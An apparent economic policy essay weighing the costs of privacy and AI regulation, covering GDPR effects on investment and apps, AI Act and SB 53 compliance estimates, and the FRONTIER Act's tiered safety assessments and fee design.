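Investors responded differently depending on where they were. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by about 21 percent relative to deals in US companies. The decline for EU investors was 13 percent, which could be due to chance. US investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the loss. One explanation is that investors farther away found it harder to judge whether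 a company complied.

The most dramatic estimate concerns phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47.2 percent. They estimate that this drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

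A University of Oxford (2022) critique argues that Google removed many of these apps itself. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would purge outdated apps, and the number in its store began to fall weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store had no similar drop. Downloads from Google's store also rose by about 16 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. This evidence gives strong reasons to doubt that the GDPR removed a third of all apps.

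But the law probably removed some apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's purge can't explain those answers. The survey doesn't measure the size of the effect, however, because it counts a developer who withdrew one app out of 20 the same as one who withdrew their only app.

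### Estimates for AI laws

Only forecasts exist of what the EU's AI Act will cost developers of high-risk systems, because the main duties do not start until December 2027. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The setup cost would be 19 to 33 percent of the annual budget of a start-up that spends €1 million a year. A medical device maker that already has such a system would pay much less.

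In November 2025 the Commission said its package of changes to digital laws, including the AI Act's postponement, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers data and cybersecurity rules, so it is not an estimate of what the AI Act costs.

In 2025 California's privacy agency estimated that rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $1.2 billion in the first year, down from about $3.5 billion for an earlier, broader draft. Narrowing the rules therefore cut the expected cost by about two-thirds, though it may also have reduced the protection they offered.

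The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants Congress to displace state laws on how developers build AI models. It cites a 2022 estimate by another think tank that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws because it is based on all 50 states having separate privacy laws, whereas the three state frontier laws are nearly identical and put most of their duties on a few large developers.

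Complying with SB 53 should be fairly cheap. If writing and following the required safety plans took ten employees at $400,000 a year each, the cost would be $4 million, or 0.8 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

### Delayed releases and the pace after SB 53

Some regulatory delays are easy to identify. In January 2018 General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt a self-driving car from standards that assume a human driver. According to ICLE, the agency took 15 months to ask for public comments and still had not decided when the company withdrew its request in 2020.

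The causes of delays to AI products are harder to establish. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. Both companies blamed European rules, mainly those on data protection and competition rather than the AI Act. Apple was also still adding European languages. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame any delay on the existing ones.

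In 2026, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic chose to limit the release of Claude Mythos. No law required either company to do so.

Frontier model releases did not obviously slow after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI released at least four major models in the first nine months of 2025, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5. It released at least four in the same months of 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra.

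That comparison proves little. If the law had reduced the expected number of releases from four to three, there would be four or more about 35 percent of the time by chance alone. Companies also decide what to call a new model, and better tools or more computing power could have sped up development by more than the law slowed it. Researchers have no comparison group, since developers sell the same models in every state. Even if they reliably found no slowdown, they would learn little about the effects of a law that required approval, since SB 53 does not make developers wait for permission.

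### The burden of a $50 million assessment

Suppose an annual safety assessment costs $50 million regardless of the developer's size. This is a high figure, enough to pay for 125 testers at $400,000 each. The table compares it with a $2 million compliance audit for developers at the FRONTIER Act's two spending thresholds and for a much larger laboratory:

| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Large laboratory |
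|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending over 36 months | $1 billion | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Average AI spending per year | $333 million | $3.33 billion | $20 billion |
| $50 million assessment | 15% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| $2 million audit | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

The assessment would be even heavier relative to revenue. The lower tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $17 million a year, so a developer that had just reached that tier would owe three times its annual revenue.

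This is a good argument for tiered duties. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act requires all large developers to pay for a yearly compliance audit, but requires only the very large ones to hire an independent verification organization.

Tiers create a different problem at the boundary. A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $9.9 billion in AI spending over 36 months would owe an extra $50 million a year if it spent another $100 million, so it might limit its spending to stay below the threshold. Tiers also leave out any small developer that builds an unusually dangerous model.

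A fee that rises with spending would reduce both problems. At 0.25 percent of AI spending, the large laboratory would pay $50 million a year and a developer at the lower threshold about $0.8 million. If the money went into a common fund, a regulator could spend it assessing whichever models seemed most dangerous, and developers would no longer choose and pay their own assessors.

Delay can cost a large developer more than the assessment. If a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year, releasing it 30 days late costs $164 million in sales, more than three times the fee. Starting the tests before the model is finished could save the developer more than finding a cheaper assessor.

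### Large firms and clear rules

Critics of regulation argue that it protects large companies, because a fixed cost is a smaller share of their budgets. Evidence from the GDPR partly supports this. Investment fell more for young companies, and a study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites initially used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated. But the drop in supplier use faded within the year.

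This argument is weaker for frontier models. Training one already costs more than most start-ups can afford, and the laws mostly exempt smaller developers. The argument is stronger for companies that sell AI for high-stakes uses. In ICLE's example, a supplier of hiring software with customers in New York City, Colorado and California has to follow three sets of definitions and duties. A large supplier can spread that legal work over many more customers.

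Supporters of regulation answer that clear rules can speed adoption, because buyers often can't judge a product's quality. A hospital may be more willing to buy a sepsis tool that has passed a demanding test. Galasso and Luo cite a 2020 study by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town in which stricter requirements helped the adoption of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, by reducing doubts about their quality. Peltzman considered whether government approval would make new drugs more attractive to buyers, but found that the costs of the 1962 law were much larger.

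There is better evidence that unclear rules slow companies down. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about 34 percent longer than the next one. Approval was faster where the FDA had published objective guidelines. Uncertainty may also explain part of the GDPR's effect on investment. Jia and colleagues note that many large platforms announced how they would comply only around the date the law took effect, which left start-ups that relied on them little time to adapt. The AI Act's late technical standards could cause similar trouble. A strict rule with a published test might therefore slow companies less than a mild but unclear one.

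ICLE would rather regulators wait for evidence before imposing detailed rules. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial human spaceflight, which barred most federal rules on passenger safety until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits that law with helping create a thriving space industry. But most commercial rockets carry satellites, not passengers, and the government still licensed launches to protect people on the ground. The industry's growth is therefore weak evidence that AI developers need freedom from rules that protect outsiders.
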